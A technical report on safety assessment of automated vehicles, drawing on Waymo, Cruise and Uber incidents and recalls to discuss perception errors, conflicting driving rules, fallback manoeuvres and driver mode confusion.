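Software can identify an object correctly and still be wrong about how it moves. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, and it did not follow in line behind the truck. A Waymo robotaxi wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup.

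In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blames the collisions on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the vehicle it was towing. Most vehicles travel roughly in the direction they point, but a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it. The company called the configuration exceptionally rare, which is probably true of the average mile, but robotaxis near that tow truck were much more likely to encounter it. All 444 recalled vehicles had the same weakness, so the first collision did not make the second less likely.

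In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a San Francisco bus that it had detected but whose movement it predicted wrongly. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections joined by a hinge. The robotaxi detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane ahead. The bus then slowed down. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software assumed the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section with it, so the robotaxi braked too late, even though the rear section was right in front of it.

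Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision, and fixed it with an update to all 300 vehicles two days after the collision. An assessor should not rely on test results from an earlier software version, because a robotaxi that handled articulated buses well in December could have failed the same test after the January release.

For both cases, useful tests would include objects that do not move the way their appearance suggests, such as a trailer swinging out of line, a car rolling backwards down a hill or a lorry carrying another lorry. These tests would check whether the software gives more weight to the motion it measures than to the motion it expects from the object's label.

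### Objects that disappear from view

Cruise's software kept the front of the bus in memory but misjudged what it was doing. A system can also drop something from memory too soon. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software after a robotaxi obeyed a police officer who was directing traffic, lost sight of the officer for a moment and had a collision. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company finished updating the vehicles on 6 November. The recall covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the vehicles had failed to stay stopped for hand signals.

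Two years earlier, Waymo (2024) had announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had confirmed, on a closed course, that Waymo's vehicles could recognise officers' instructions. This is compatible with the later event, because a car that recognises a raised hand may still stop obeying it when a van drives between the car and the officer.

An assessor might test the second ability by having a lorry pass between the car and the officer. A lorry 15 metres long that passes at 5 metres a second hides the officer for about three seconds. If the software deletes any object it has not detected for one second, it may also lose the instruction to stop. If it keeps every object forever, the car will wait for officers who have left. The test should therefore include an officer who reappears with the same signal, one who reappears with a different signal and one who walks away while hidden. The motorway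 system needs similar tests with a worker who waves traffic past the cones.

### Braking for things that are not there

Systems also detect objects that do not exist, or treat harmless ones as dangerous. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind. Cruise gave three possible reasons: the software might mispredict the path of the road user behind, the sensors might lose precision because that road user was so close, or the system might react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead, which is the only one of the three that is phantom braking in the usual sense.

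NHTSA had opened its investigation after three rear-end collisions, all with a safety driver on board. Cruise presented data in which its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but NHTSA still asked for a recall. This seems reasonable, since the driver behind may anticipate unnecessary braking by a human, for example one looking for a parking space, but has little chance of anticipating a software error.

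Very low error rates can still produce many false alarms. If a camera system analyses ten frames a second and reports a nonexistent obstacle once in a million frames, one car would have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have more than 1,000 false alarms a day.

Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by making the system wait for confirmation, but at 130 km/h the car travels 3.6 metres during each extra frame. Uber's test car took this approach to an extreme because the company was worried about false alarms. When the car detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. At 45 mph, the car travels 20 metres in that second.

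The sensitivity of the detector affects both how many objects it misses and how many false alarms it raises, so an assessor should ask for both rates at the same settings. Otherwise, a supplier could quote the miss rate from a very sensitive detector and the false alarm rate from a less sensitive one, although no car can achieve both at once.

### Sensors that degrade unnoticed

A camera that stops working is fairly easy to deal with because the system can detect that the images have stopped. Molloy and McDermid consider total failure rare in modern cameras and worry more about intermittent faults and processing errors, some of which are hard for software to detect while the car is driving. Cameras also perform poorly in low light and handle scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, such as tunnel exits, less well than human eyes do.

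Fog, glare and dirt are similarly dangerous because they reduce the number of objects the software detects, so its output can resemble that from an empty road. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in their training data, which makes the software's own confidence score a weak safeguard.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies mainly on cameras. The investigation followed four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The regulator wanted to know whether the system could detect that visibility was poor and respond appropriately. This ability is separate from how far the cameras can see, and a car with mediocre cameras can be safer than one with excellent cameras if it is better at detecting when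 to slow down and alert the driver.

An assessor can gradually degrade the sensors to test whether the system overestimates how far away it can detect objects. The team might spread dirt on the camera in small steps, or drive towards a low sun, and each time record the distance at which the system detects a cone and the system's own estimate of that distance. The car becomes dangerous when the actual distance falls well below the estimate. The system can also check its cameras against the radar and the map. If the radar detects a lorry 80 metres ahead and the camera does not, or if the map contains a large sign that no camera has detected, the cameras may be unreliable. These checks can miss some failures, because the radar may also fail to detect a stationary cone.

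### Guide words for perception

The failures described so far were already known. To look for others, Molloy and McDermid adapt the guide words of HAZOP to perception systems. Analysts ask whether an output could be missing (omission), present when it should not be (commission) or wrong (incorrect). Applying these guide words to the steps of the perception chain gives the following results for the closed motorway lane.

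| Output | Omission | Commission | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Glare hides the cones | The system reports a cone where there is only a reflection | The system places a cone in the wrong lane |
| Label | The system detects a worker but cannot label them | The system labels a picture on a van as a worker | The system labels a fallen cone as litter |
| Track | The system drops a worker who walks behind a lorry | The system keeps a cone that the crew has removed | The system merges two workers into one object |
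| Predicted path | The system predicts no path for a worker about to cross | The system expects a cone to move | The system expects a worker to walk away from traffic when they are walking towards it |

The table also needs a row for the scene as a whole. A car may detect and label every cone but not recognise that together they close the lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives failure to recognise the construction zone as one of two reasons why robotaxis drove at speed through motorway roadworks.

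Molloy and McDermid use the term "hazardous internal system state" for a car's picture of the road that differs significantly from reality. Every picture is slightly late and imprecise, so for each cell the analysts have to decide how large an error the car can tolerate. Placing a cone 10 centimetres from its true position is harmless, but an error of 3 metres could put it in another lane.

### Testing with unfamiliar objects

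An ordinary test set contains the same kinds of objects as the training data, so a good score on it is weak evidence that the software can handle an unusual object, such as a sofa in the road. Researchers have built public test sets, such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, with street scenes containing objects that standard driving datasets do not label. The software has to mark the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects.

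One common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly marks as unfamiliar when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In a two-megapixel image that is almost entirely ordinary road and buildings, even a score of 1% means about 20,000 wrongly marked pixels, enough to fill a square 140 pixels wide. The car may brake if these pixels form one patch in the middle of the lane, but they may do no harm if they are scattered along the edges of buildings. The measure does not distinguish between these cases. It also does not show whether the missed 5% of unfamiliar pixels are slivers around many objects or the whole of a small one.

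A public set of test objects also becomes less useful as developers train on similar objects until these are no longer unfamiliar. An assessor should keep some objects secret and choose them after the developer has frozen the software. Generated images can supply many more objects, but testing a few real ones on a track helps check whether the lidar and radar respond as expected from the images.

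In the Tempe crash, Uber's software at times labelled the pedestrian "other", which is roughly the correct answer in a test of unfamiliar objects, but it then assumed that she was standing still. This suggests that the test should continue until the car has responded, and that passing should depend on whether the car slowed down or kept clear, which it can do without identifying the object.

### Why ten missed frames are not ten independent accidents

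Many perception tests report a miss rate per frame. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) argue that this is the wrong unit for safety and instead use an error sequence, meaning the errors of one component over time. A car that misses an obstacle in a single frame can brake slightly harder afterwards, but if it keeps missing the obstacle, eventually even full braking will not prevent a collision.

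The motorway system shows where this point lies. At 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop. If its camera can first make out the cones at 145 metres, the car has 36 metres, or about one second, in which to detect them. At ten frames a second, if it misses them in ten consecutive frames, it will hit them unless the driver reacts.

Assume the camera misses 1% of cones in any given frame. If the misses are independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of ten in a row is

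$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

This would never happen in the lifetime of any fleet. But misses usually have causes that last longer than a tenth of a second, such as a low sun or a cone covered in mud. Suppose instead that one set of cones in a thousand is invisible to the system in every frame, and that it misses the rest at random about 0.9% of the time. The overall miss rate is still 1%:

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009 \approx 0.01$$

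The probability of ten straight misses is now

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^{10} \approx 10^{-3}$$

The second system is 10<sup>17</sup> times more likely to hit the cones, but a test that counts frames cannot distinguish between them. If a fleet using the second system met 10,000 lane closures a day and no driver stepped in, about ten cars a day would drive into the cones.

A million frames showing 500 lane closures test the vehicle on only 500 lane closures, so an assessor should ask for results per object, including the longest run of missed frames for each one. Assessors should also be cautious about claims that using two sensors makes a failure extremely unlikely. If a camera and a lidar each miss one object in a thousand, multiplying the rates gives one in a million, but that assumes the misses are independent, and thick fog can affect both sensors at once.

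Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method works backwards from dangerous behaviour. Analysts model the car and the road in a particular scenario, work out how long the car could go without braking before it crashed, and derive the pattern of perception errors that would cause the crash. The pattern might be a total time without detection, in one stretch or several. The result is a limit on how often the pattern may occur, which developers can test against and include in the safety case.

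The method depends on choosing the right kind of error to limit. For the Tempe crash, analysts would have needed a limit on changes of label, since a limit on missed detections would not have helped. They would probably have thought of this only if they knew that the system discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed, so whoever does this analysis needs access to the design.

### Signs and images altered to deceive

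People can also alter a sign or an image so that a human reads it correctly and the software does not. Researchers have repeatedly shown this with individual neural networks, including with physical signs. Their results on production cars are more mixed, and an alteration that works reliably on one car model often fails on another. One reason is that some cars keep a sign in memory once they have read it, so an alteration meant to hide the sign has to work from the first moment the camera could detect it. An assessor should not treat a laboratory success rate as the risk on the road, or assume that another car is safe because one resisted the alteration. Tests with faded, dirty and vandalised signs are worthwhile in any case, because cars will encounter such signs even without a deliberate attack.

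### Driving models without an object list

Some newer systems use an end-to-end model, a neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking. It may have no explicit list of objects, which removes some of the weak points described above. It has no hand-written rule that discards an object's history when its label changes, so the fault in Uber's software could not occur in the same form. The model can also learn that drivers stop in front of a chain without having a category for chains.

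A learned system needs to have learned from enough similar situations. If its training data contain few chains, it may drive through them just as a conventional system might. It can also lose track of a hidden officer, because it has to carry information from one moment to the next and may not keep the right information for long enough.

These failures are harder to inspect in an end-to-end model. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's system had recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that perception errors can be measured against what was there, while planning has no single correct answer. An assessor who has only a planned path to examine may not notice a perception error until the path becomes dangerous. For example, when a car stops at a junction, the path doesn't show whether it stopped for the officer or for the vehicle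 in front.

Many developers add outputs that show which objects the model has detected. These help, but the model may not use them when it plans its path. A more direct test is to change the scene and see whether the driving changes. Engineers can take a recording in which the car stops for an officer, remove the officer and run the model again. If the model still plans to stop, it was probably reacting to something else, and stopping in the original recording is poor evidence that it will stop for other officers.

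## Checking decisions made after the scene has been recognised

The motorway system can detect the cones, the worker behind them and the lorry in the next lane, predict correctly where each will go, and still choose the wrong action. The software may have no rule for a worker who waves it forward. If it cannot both stay out of a closed lane and keep its distance from a lorry, it may follow the wrong rule. It may start braking at a distance that is enough at 80 km/h but not at 130 km/h. It may also pull over after a bump, which is usually sensible, when someone is lying under the car.

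Engineers can separate decision failures from perception failures by replaying a situation in simulation and giving the decision software a perfect description of the scene. If the car still makes a mistake, such as driving into a closed lane, better cameras will not help. If it no longer makes the mistake, perception was at least part of the problem. This test is harder to run on an end-to-end model, which may have no point where engineers can insert the description.

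### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather, and Waymo reported no injuries. Waymo told NHTSA that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross but had continued at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, which "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads.

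The filing does not explain why the speed of the road matters. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road is itself risky, because the driver behind may not expect it. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *L* the harm to expect from driving into deep water, and *S* the harm to expect from stopping. The car should stop when

$$pL > S, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{S}{L}$$

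In an invented example, *S* is 1 and *L* is 100 on a slow road, so the car should stop if the probability of deep water is above 1%. On a faster road a rear-end collision does more damage, so the designers raise *S* to 5, and the threshold becomes 5%. But driving into deep water is also worse at higher speed. If *L* rises to 500, the threshold should stay at 1%, and designers who adjust only *S* will have a car that keeps driving when the probability of deep water is as high as 5%.

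A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². At 10 mph it needs just over 3 metres, and the traffic behind has usually slowed down too. Slowing down is therefore a good first response to a flood, provided the software uses the extra time to reassess the situation rather than just continuing slowly.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This was a sensible emergency measure, but it made the cars less likely to encounter a flooded road without correcting the faulty decision to drive onto one. A car could still make the same mistake if a water main burst on a dry day. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final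 remedy and required an amended report.

### Closed lanes and competing priorities

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes began in the same month. On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing ramp closures and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the neighbouring lane and entered lanes where crews were working. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post by a passenger who described a car that went through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police.

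In its June recall of 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the roadworks, or both. The difference matters to an assessor because better perception would help a car that did not recognise the roadworks, but not one that recognised them and entered anyway, which needs different priorities. Waymo did not specify in the filing how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

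Planning software often gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest total, so wrong priorities could send a car through cones. Suppose the Level 3 car is driving beside a closed lane when a lorry drifts towards the car. The software assigns 20 points to staying in the lane (a 20% chance of a collision with a 100-point penalty), 15 to braking hard and 10 to crossing the cones, and therefore crosses the cones. It treats the closed lane as empty space, so the 10 points don't include the risk of hitting a worker who might step out from behind a parked truck.

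Raising the penalty for crossing cones to 1,000 would keep the car out of the closed lane, even when that lane is visibly empty and a wrong-way driver is about to hit the car head-on. A strict ranking of rules has the same weakness. The rule's priority has to depend on what is behind the cones and whether braking would be enough, so an assessor should ask for the conditions attached to a rule as well as its rank.

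Waymo's June update addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a zone, which is useful because the software does not have to be certain. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June. Barmann reported on 30 July that the return to Bay Area freeways was still a few days away.

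The incursions started again in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

There were 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, so the June update clearly did not solve the problem. It may still have helped, since the fleet may have passed far more closures in the autumn. The incidents also cannot be treated as 24 independent events, because several cars may have made the same mistake at the same closure on the same day. A test with a handful of closures could easily have missed the failures that remained after the update.

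California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, restricted Waymo on 11 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing all traffic on Interstate 280 (a traffic break). According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The cause might be a missing rule, a wrong priority or a failure to recognise what the police were doing, and nobody can tell which from a video taken outside the car.

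The ban covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier corrective measures had not stopped the incursions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

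Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". It also points to its overall record, and by its own count its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record helps show whether the cars are safer on average, but it is weak evidence about this hazard. A robotaxi that drives past road workers without hitting anyone is not counted as a crash, and most of the trips behind the statistics probably did not pass freeway roadworks. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but seven of them rarely do so at once for what may be the same reason.

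Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, covering its whole driverless fleet. Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV is right to require both, because a car could pass a detection test and still cross the cones.

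### Moving off after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

In January 2024, Cruise published two reviews it had commissioned. One, an analysis of the car's behaviour by the engineering firm Exponent, found that the software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to leave the traffic lane after a minor collision to avoid obstructing other drivers, and the software did so. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that a person was trapped.

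Perception failed here, but the design of the decision-making made the failure much worse. The car had detected a pedestrian in the road and then an impact. Together, these were good grounds for suspecting that she might be close to the wheels, even though her location was unknown. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The software needed a rule against moving the car until somebody had confirmed that no one was under it.

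Cruise stressed that a human driver had caused the first collision and that the robotaxi had braked hard before the second. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would mean an average of one such collision every three and a half months to just under three years.

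In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman argued that Cruise's car should have responded to the crash in the neighbouring lane before it became involved itself, and that a plan to reach a minimal risk condition is not enough in a complicated situation. The second point seems right, because the car was following its plan to reach a safer place when it dragged the pedestrian.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with the authorities and found that company representatives had not plainly told regulators about the dragging. They had relied on a video to show it, and the video did not always play properly. The lesson for an outside assessor is to ask for the software's log and the recording up to the car's final stop, because a recording that ended at the first stop would have made the car's behaviour look reasonable.

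### Where stopping is dangerous

A car should stop and stay put when a person may be under it, as in the Cruise crash, but the crash does not show that a car should do this whenever something goes wrong, because in other situations the same response can kill someone.

A Level 3 system that stops in a live motorway lane at the cones around roadworks, because nobody has responded to its takeover request, may protect the road workers but endanger its own passengers. A driver who approaches from behind at 130 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 120 metres away, the driver will hit it at around 80 km/h. Hazard lights help only once the driver can see them, so the system should start slowing down early, where following drivers have a clear view.

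Stopping immediately on a level crossing is indefensible because trains take so long to stop. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs almost 800 metres. A car that has stopped on the rails can drive 15 metres in about five and a half seconds if it accelerates gently, at 1 m/s². If its software orders an immediate stop because a sensor has failed, the car stays on the rails to avoid a much smaller risk. With one camera out of action, driving 15 metres slowly is nearly always safer than staying there.

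Fire engines create a different problem, because a stopped car may be in no danger itself but still obstruct them. The usual rule is to pull to the side and stop, but on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a car that stops right away blocks the road. It needs to continue to the next gap, even with a siren behind it. Sierra Daily News reports that California's new rules also let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter. Cars already inside must leave, which a robotaxi cannot do if its only response to an emergency is to stop.

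### Looking for these failures before release

An assessor can use four kinds of check to look for bad decisions. The comments on what each check would have revealed in the Waymo and Cruise cases benefit from hindsight. Designing a test for a crash that has already happened is much easier than choosing that test beforehand from thousands of possibilities.

A useful first step is to make a table of rules that can conflict. The team lists every rule the car is supposed to follow and checks each pair for situations that would force the car to break one. It then decides which rule should take priority, and under what conditions.

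| Rule | Rule it can conflict with | Situation | Response to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of closed lanes | Keep clear of other vehicles | A lorry drifts towards the car beside the cones | Brake first, and cross the cones only to avoid a worse collision where the space is visibly empty |
| Stay out of deep water | Do not stop on a fast road | Water covers a 40 mph road | Slow early and stop before the water unless it is clearly shallow |
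| Clear the lane after a collision | Do not move if someone may be near the wheels | A pedestrian disappears from view at the moment of impact | Stay still until someone has checked |
| Keep up with the speed of the road | Obey the police | Patrol cars slow all lanes | Stay behind them |

Forty rules form 780 pairs, which a team can review in a few weeks. They also form 9,880 sets of three, too many to discuss one by one, so it makes sense to concentrate on rules about stopping, leaving the lane and giving way. In hindsight, the first row describes the wrong priority that Waymo cited as one possible cause in the Bay Area. The second would have exposed the choice in San Antonio. The third would have led the team to ask the right question about Cruise's car, but only if someone had thought to add that row's second rule to the list, because the table only shows conflicts between rules that have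 been written down.

A list of required driving behaviours, such as merging, giving way to pedestrians, following a police officer's signals and responding to a flooded road, can help assessors find missing rules. The requirements need precise wording. The San Antonio car would have passed "Responds to flooding" because it slowed down. It would have failed "Stops before water that may be too deep, at every speed at which the car operates", provided that the team tested it on faster roads as well as on a 25 mph street.

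The description of the required behaviour should also state how long it must last. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) recorded that Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then set off again too soon. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this. For freeways, separate entries for ramp closure signs, cones in the car's own lane and cones in the neighbouring lane would probably have revealed some of the failures that Waymo found in April and May. A single entry for "roadworks" might have missed them, because a car can handle one layout well and another badly. For Cruise, an entry such as "stays still after hitting a pedestrian" would have been only a partial check, because the car would have passed if the test conditions let its software classify the impact correctly.

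Many simulated tests end at the first collision, since the car has already failed. An assessor should let some of them run for another minute or so. The team can vary where the injured person ends up, which sensors the impact has damaged and how the software classifies the collision. The classification matters most for the Cruise case, where the car made a dangerous choice because its software had misclassified the collision. The simulator also has to represent a person on the ground or under a car. If it removes pedestrians once a car hits them, or leaves them standing, the robotaxi will appear to pull over safely. Track tests with dummies can check whether the simulation is realistic enough.

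The same approach works for mistakes other than collisions. A test that continued after the car drove past the first cone would have shown whether the car slowed down, tried to leave or carried on at speed. Waymo's June update added slowing in this situation, which suggests that the earlier software did not slow the car reliably. In the flood case, a longer test would have shown whether the car changed its decision as the water got deeper or kept going slowly.

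Finally, the assessor should check every fallback manoeuvre in every type of place where the car might need it.

| Fallback | Motorway lane after a bend | Level crossing | Narrow street, fire engine behind | Person possibly under the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Risk of a high-speed rear-end collision | Risk of being in the path of a train | Blocks the fire engine | Correct |
| Pull over | Good if the shoulder is free | Good once the car is clear of the rails | Good if there is a gap | May drag the person |
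| Drive on slowly to a better place | Acceptable for a short distance | Correct if the way out is clear | Correct if there is no gap | May drag the person |

No action in the table is safe in every situation, so the car needs a way to tell which situation it is in. A map can show bends and level crossings, but only sensors or a person can determine whether someone is under the car. In hindsight, the last column, which covers a person under the car, would have ruled out Cruise's pull-over. A column for flooded roads would have ruled out driving on slowly in San Antonio. A column for closed lanes would have required Waymo to specify what a car should do after passing the cones, where both stopping and continuing can endanger workers.

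Sometimes moving and staying put are both dangerous. If a car hits someone on a level crossing and the person may be underneath, moving could kill that person, but a train could kill everyone if the car stays. No fallback is acceptable at that point, so the requirement has to apply earlier. The car must not drive onto the rails until the crossing and the space beyond it are clear.

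## Finding mode confusion between driver and vehicle

Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about which decisions the car is making, and it can happen even when the car's software makes good decisions. For example, a driver who thinks the car is steering when only its speed control is on may not steer when the road bends.

### What counts as mode confusion

Suppose a car with lane keeping drifts out of its lane on a bend. If the driver thought lane keeping was on when it had switched off, the problem is mode confusion. If the driver knew it was on but expected it to handle a bend that was too sharp for it, the problem is overtrust. If the driver knew the mode and its limits but was reading a message, the problem is inattention.

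Some drivers don't know which features their cars have. *Do I have it?* reports a survey of 1,487 US owners whose cars came with adaptive cruise control (which also keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead) and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1% believed their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% believed it had no lane keeping.

Researchers define mode confusion differently. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) separates it from complacency, which is reduced vigilance from relying too much on automation. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, use the term more broadly to include drivers who know the mode but misunderstand their duties in it. Both mistakes can be fatal, but the narrow definition is more useful to an assessor because they need different remedies. A clearer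 mode display may help a driver who mistakes the mode, but it won't help one who reads the display correctly and overestimates the system.

### From cockpits to cars

Aviation researchers, notably Nadine Sarter and David Woods, identified poor mode awareness as a critical problem in automated cockpits. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. A captain had set the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner to climb to 5,000 feet and level off there. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This put the autopilot back into a climbing mode with no limit, and the aircraft reached about 5,500 feet before it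 levelled off. The only warning that the limit was no longer armed was a small window on the panel that had gone blank.

Nancy Leveson, who also developed STPA, compiled a list of about 15 design features that tend to cause such errors. One is the "indirect" mode change, which happens without operator input. Leveson and the NASA researcher Everett Palmer went through a formal description of the MD-88's autopilot by hand and found the indirect change there.

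Much simpler machines can have the same flaw. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (1997), Andre and Degani describe a drive on which Degani set the cruise control to 40 mph on a rainy night, then pressed the accelerator to keep up with faster traffic and drove at 60 mph for about 10 miles. By the exit, Degani had forgotten about the cruise control and lifted off the pedal to coast down the ramp. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again and the car surged into a junction, which was luckily empty. The switches looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and waiting, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls which state it was in.

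Methods for finding such flaws in aircraft also work well for cars, because the methods depend only on the modes and the events that change them. But pilots train for a particular type of aircraft, while a driver may pick up an unfamiliar hire car and be on a motorway five minutes later.

### Design features that confuse drivers

According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that responds differently to the same input in different modes. An assessor can therefore check the design for such inputs before anyone drives the car.

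Silent mode changes, like the MD-88's, are the most obvious feature to look for. Another is a control with several effects. In some cars, a short press on the accelerator briefly overrides the set speed, while a long press switches the speed control off. Controls that are too close together cause similar problems. The researcher Mica Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and several times made it speed up when she meant to change lanes, because the automation lever was just below the indicator lever.

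Partial deactivation is harder to follow, because a single action switches off one function and leaves another running. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) compared the owner's manuals of nine car brands. Braking switches off adaptive cruise control in all nine brands but lane keeping in only five. Turning the wheel switches off lane keeping in five brands and adaptive cruise control in none.

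The team then asked 838 people online who would be in control after each action. When asked about a driver turning the wheel in a Level 2 car, 46.1% expected the driver to be responsible for speed, which is wrong for all nine brands. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people seem to have been fairly sure of their wrong answers. However, the survey measured expectations about an imagined car, and only 229 respondents had used both features.

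Manufacturers could make the rule simpler by switching everything off whenever the driver intervenes, but this can discourage drivers from intervening. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that drivers who were used to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations.

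Similar displays and names make modes harder to tell apart, especially when one car has several levels of automation. BMW's "Assisted Driving Mode" requires hands on the wheel and its "Assisted Driving Mode Plus" does not, but the word "Plus" doesn't make that difference clear. Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2 systems, while BMW's Personal Pilot and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot are Level 3, so the word "pilot" does not indicate whether the driver may stop watching the road. NHTSA included names in its comparison of Autopilot with rival systems. It is hard to know how much confusion a better name would prevent because most studies examine names, displays and driver characteristics separately, as Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out.

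### A worked example

One example is a car with three modes: off, speed control only, and speed control with steering. One button switches the system on and off, and braking also switches it off. While the system is on, it steers whenever its camera can find the lane markings. It stops steering if the markings fade and resumes when they reappear, without signaling either change. The driver's mental model, or idea of how the system works, has only two states: off, and speed control with steering.

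| Event | Car's state | Driver's belief | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | Off | Off | Yes |
| Driver presses the button | Speed and steering | Speed and steering | Yes |
| Markings fade | Speed only | Speed and steering | No |
| Markings reappear | Speed and steering | Speed and steering | Yes |
| Driver brakes | Off | Off | Yes |

If the road is straight where the markings are missing, nothing happens and the driver never finds out, which can strengthen the wrong belief. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that continues straight at 130 km/h with 90 centimetres to spare on each side crosses the lane line after about 42 metres, or 1.2 seconds.

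An obvious repair is a chime when the steering drops out. This fixes the mismatch in the table, but the table follows only one sequence of events. Rushby's method, model checking, uses a program to try every event in every state that the car and driver can reach. Here it would find two remaining problems:

- The driver switches the system on where the markings have already worn away. The steering never starts, so it never drops out and there is no chime.
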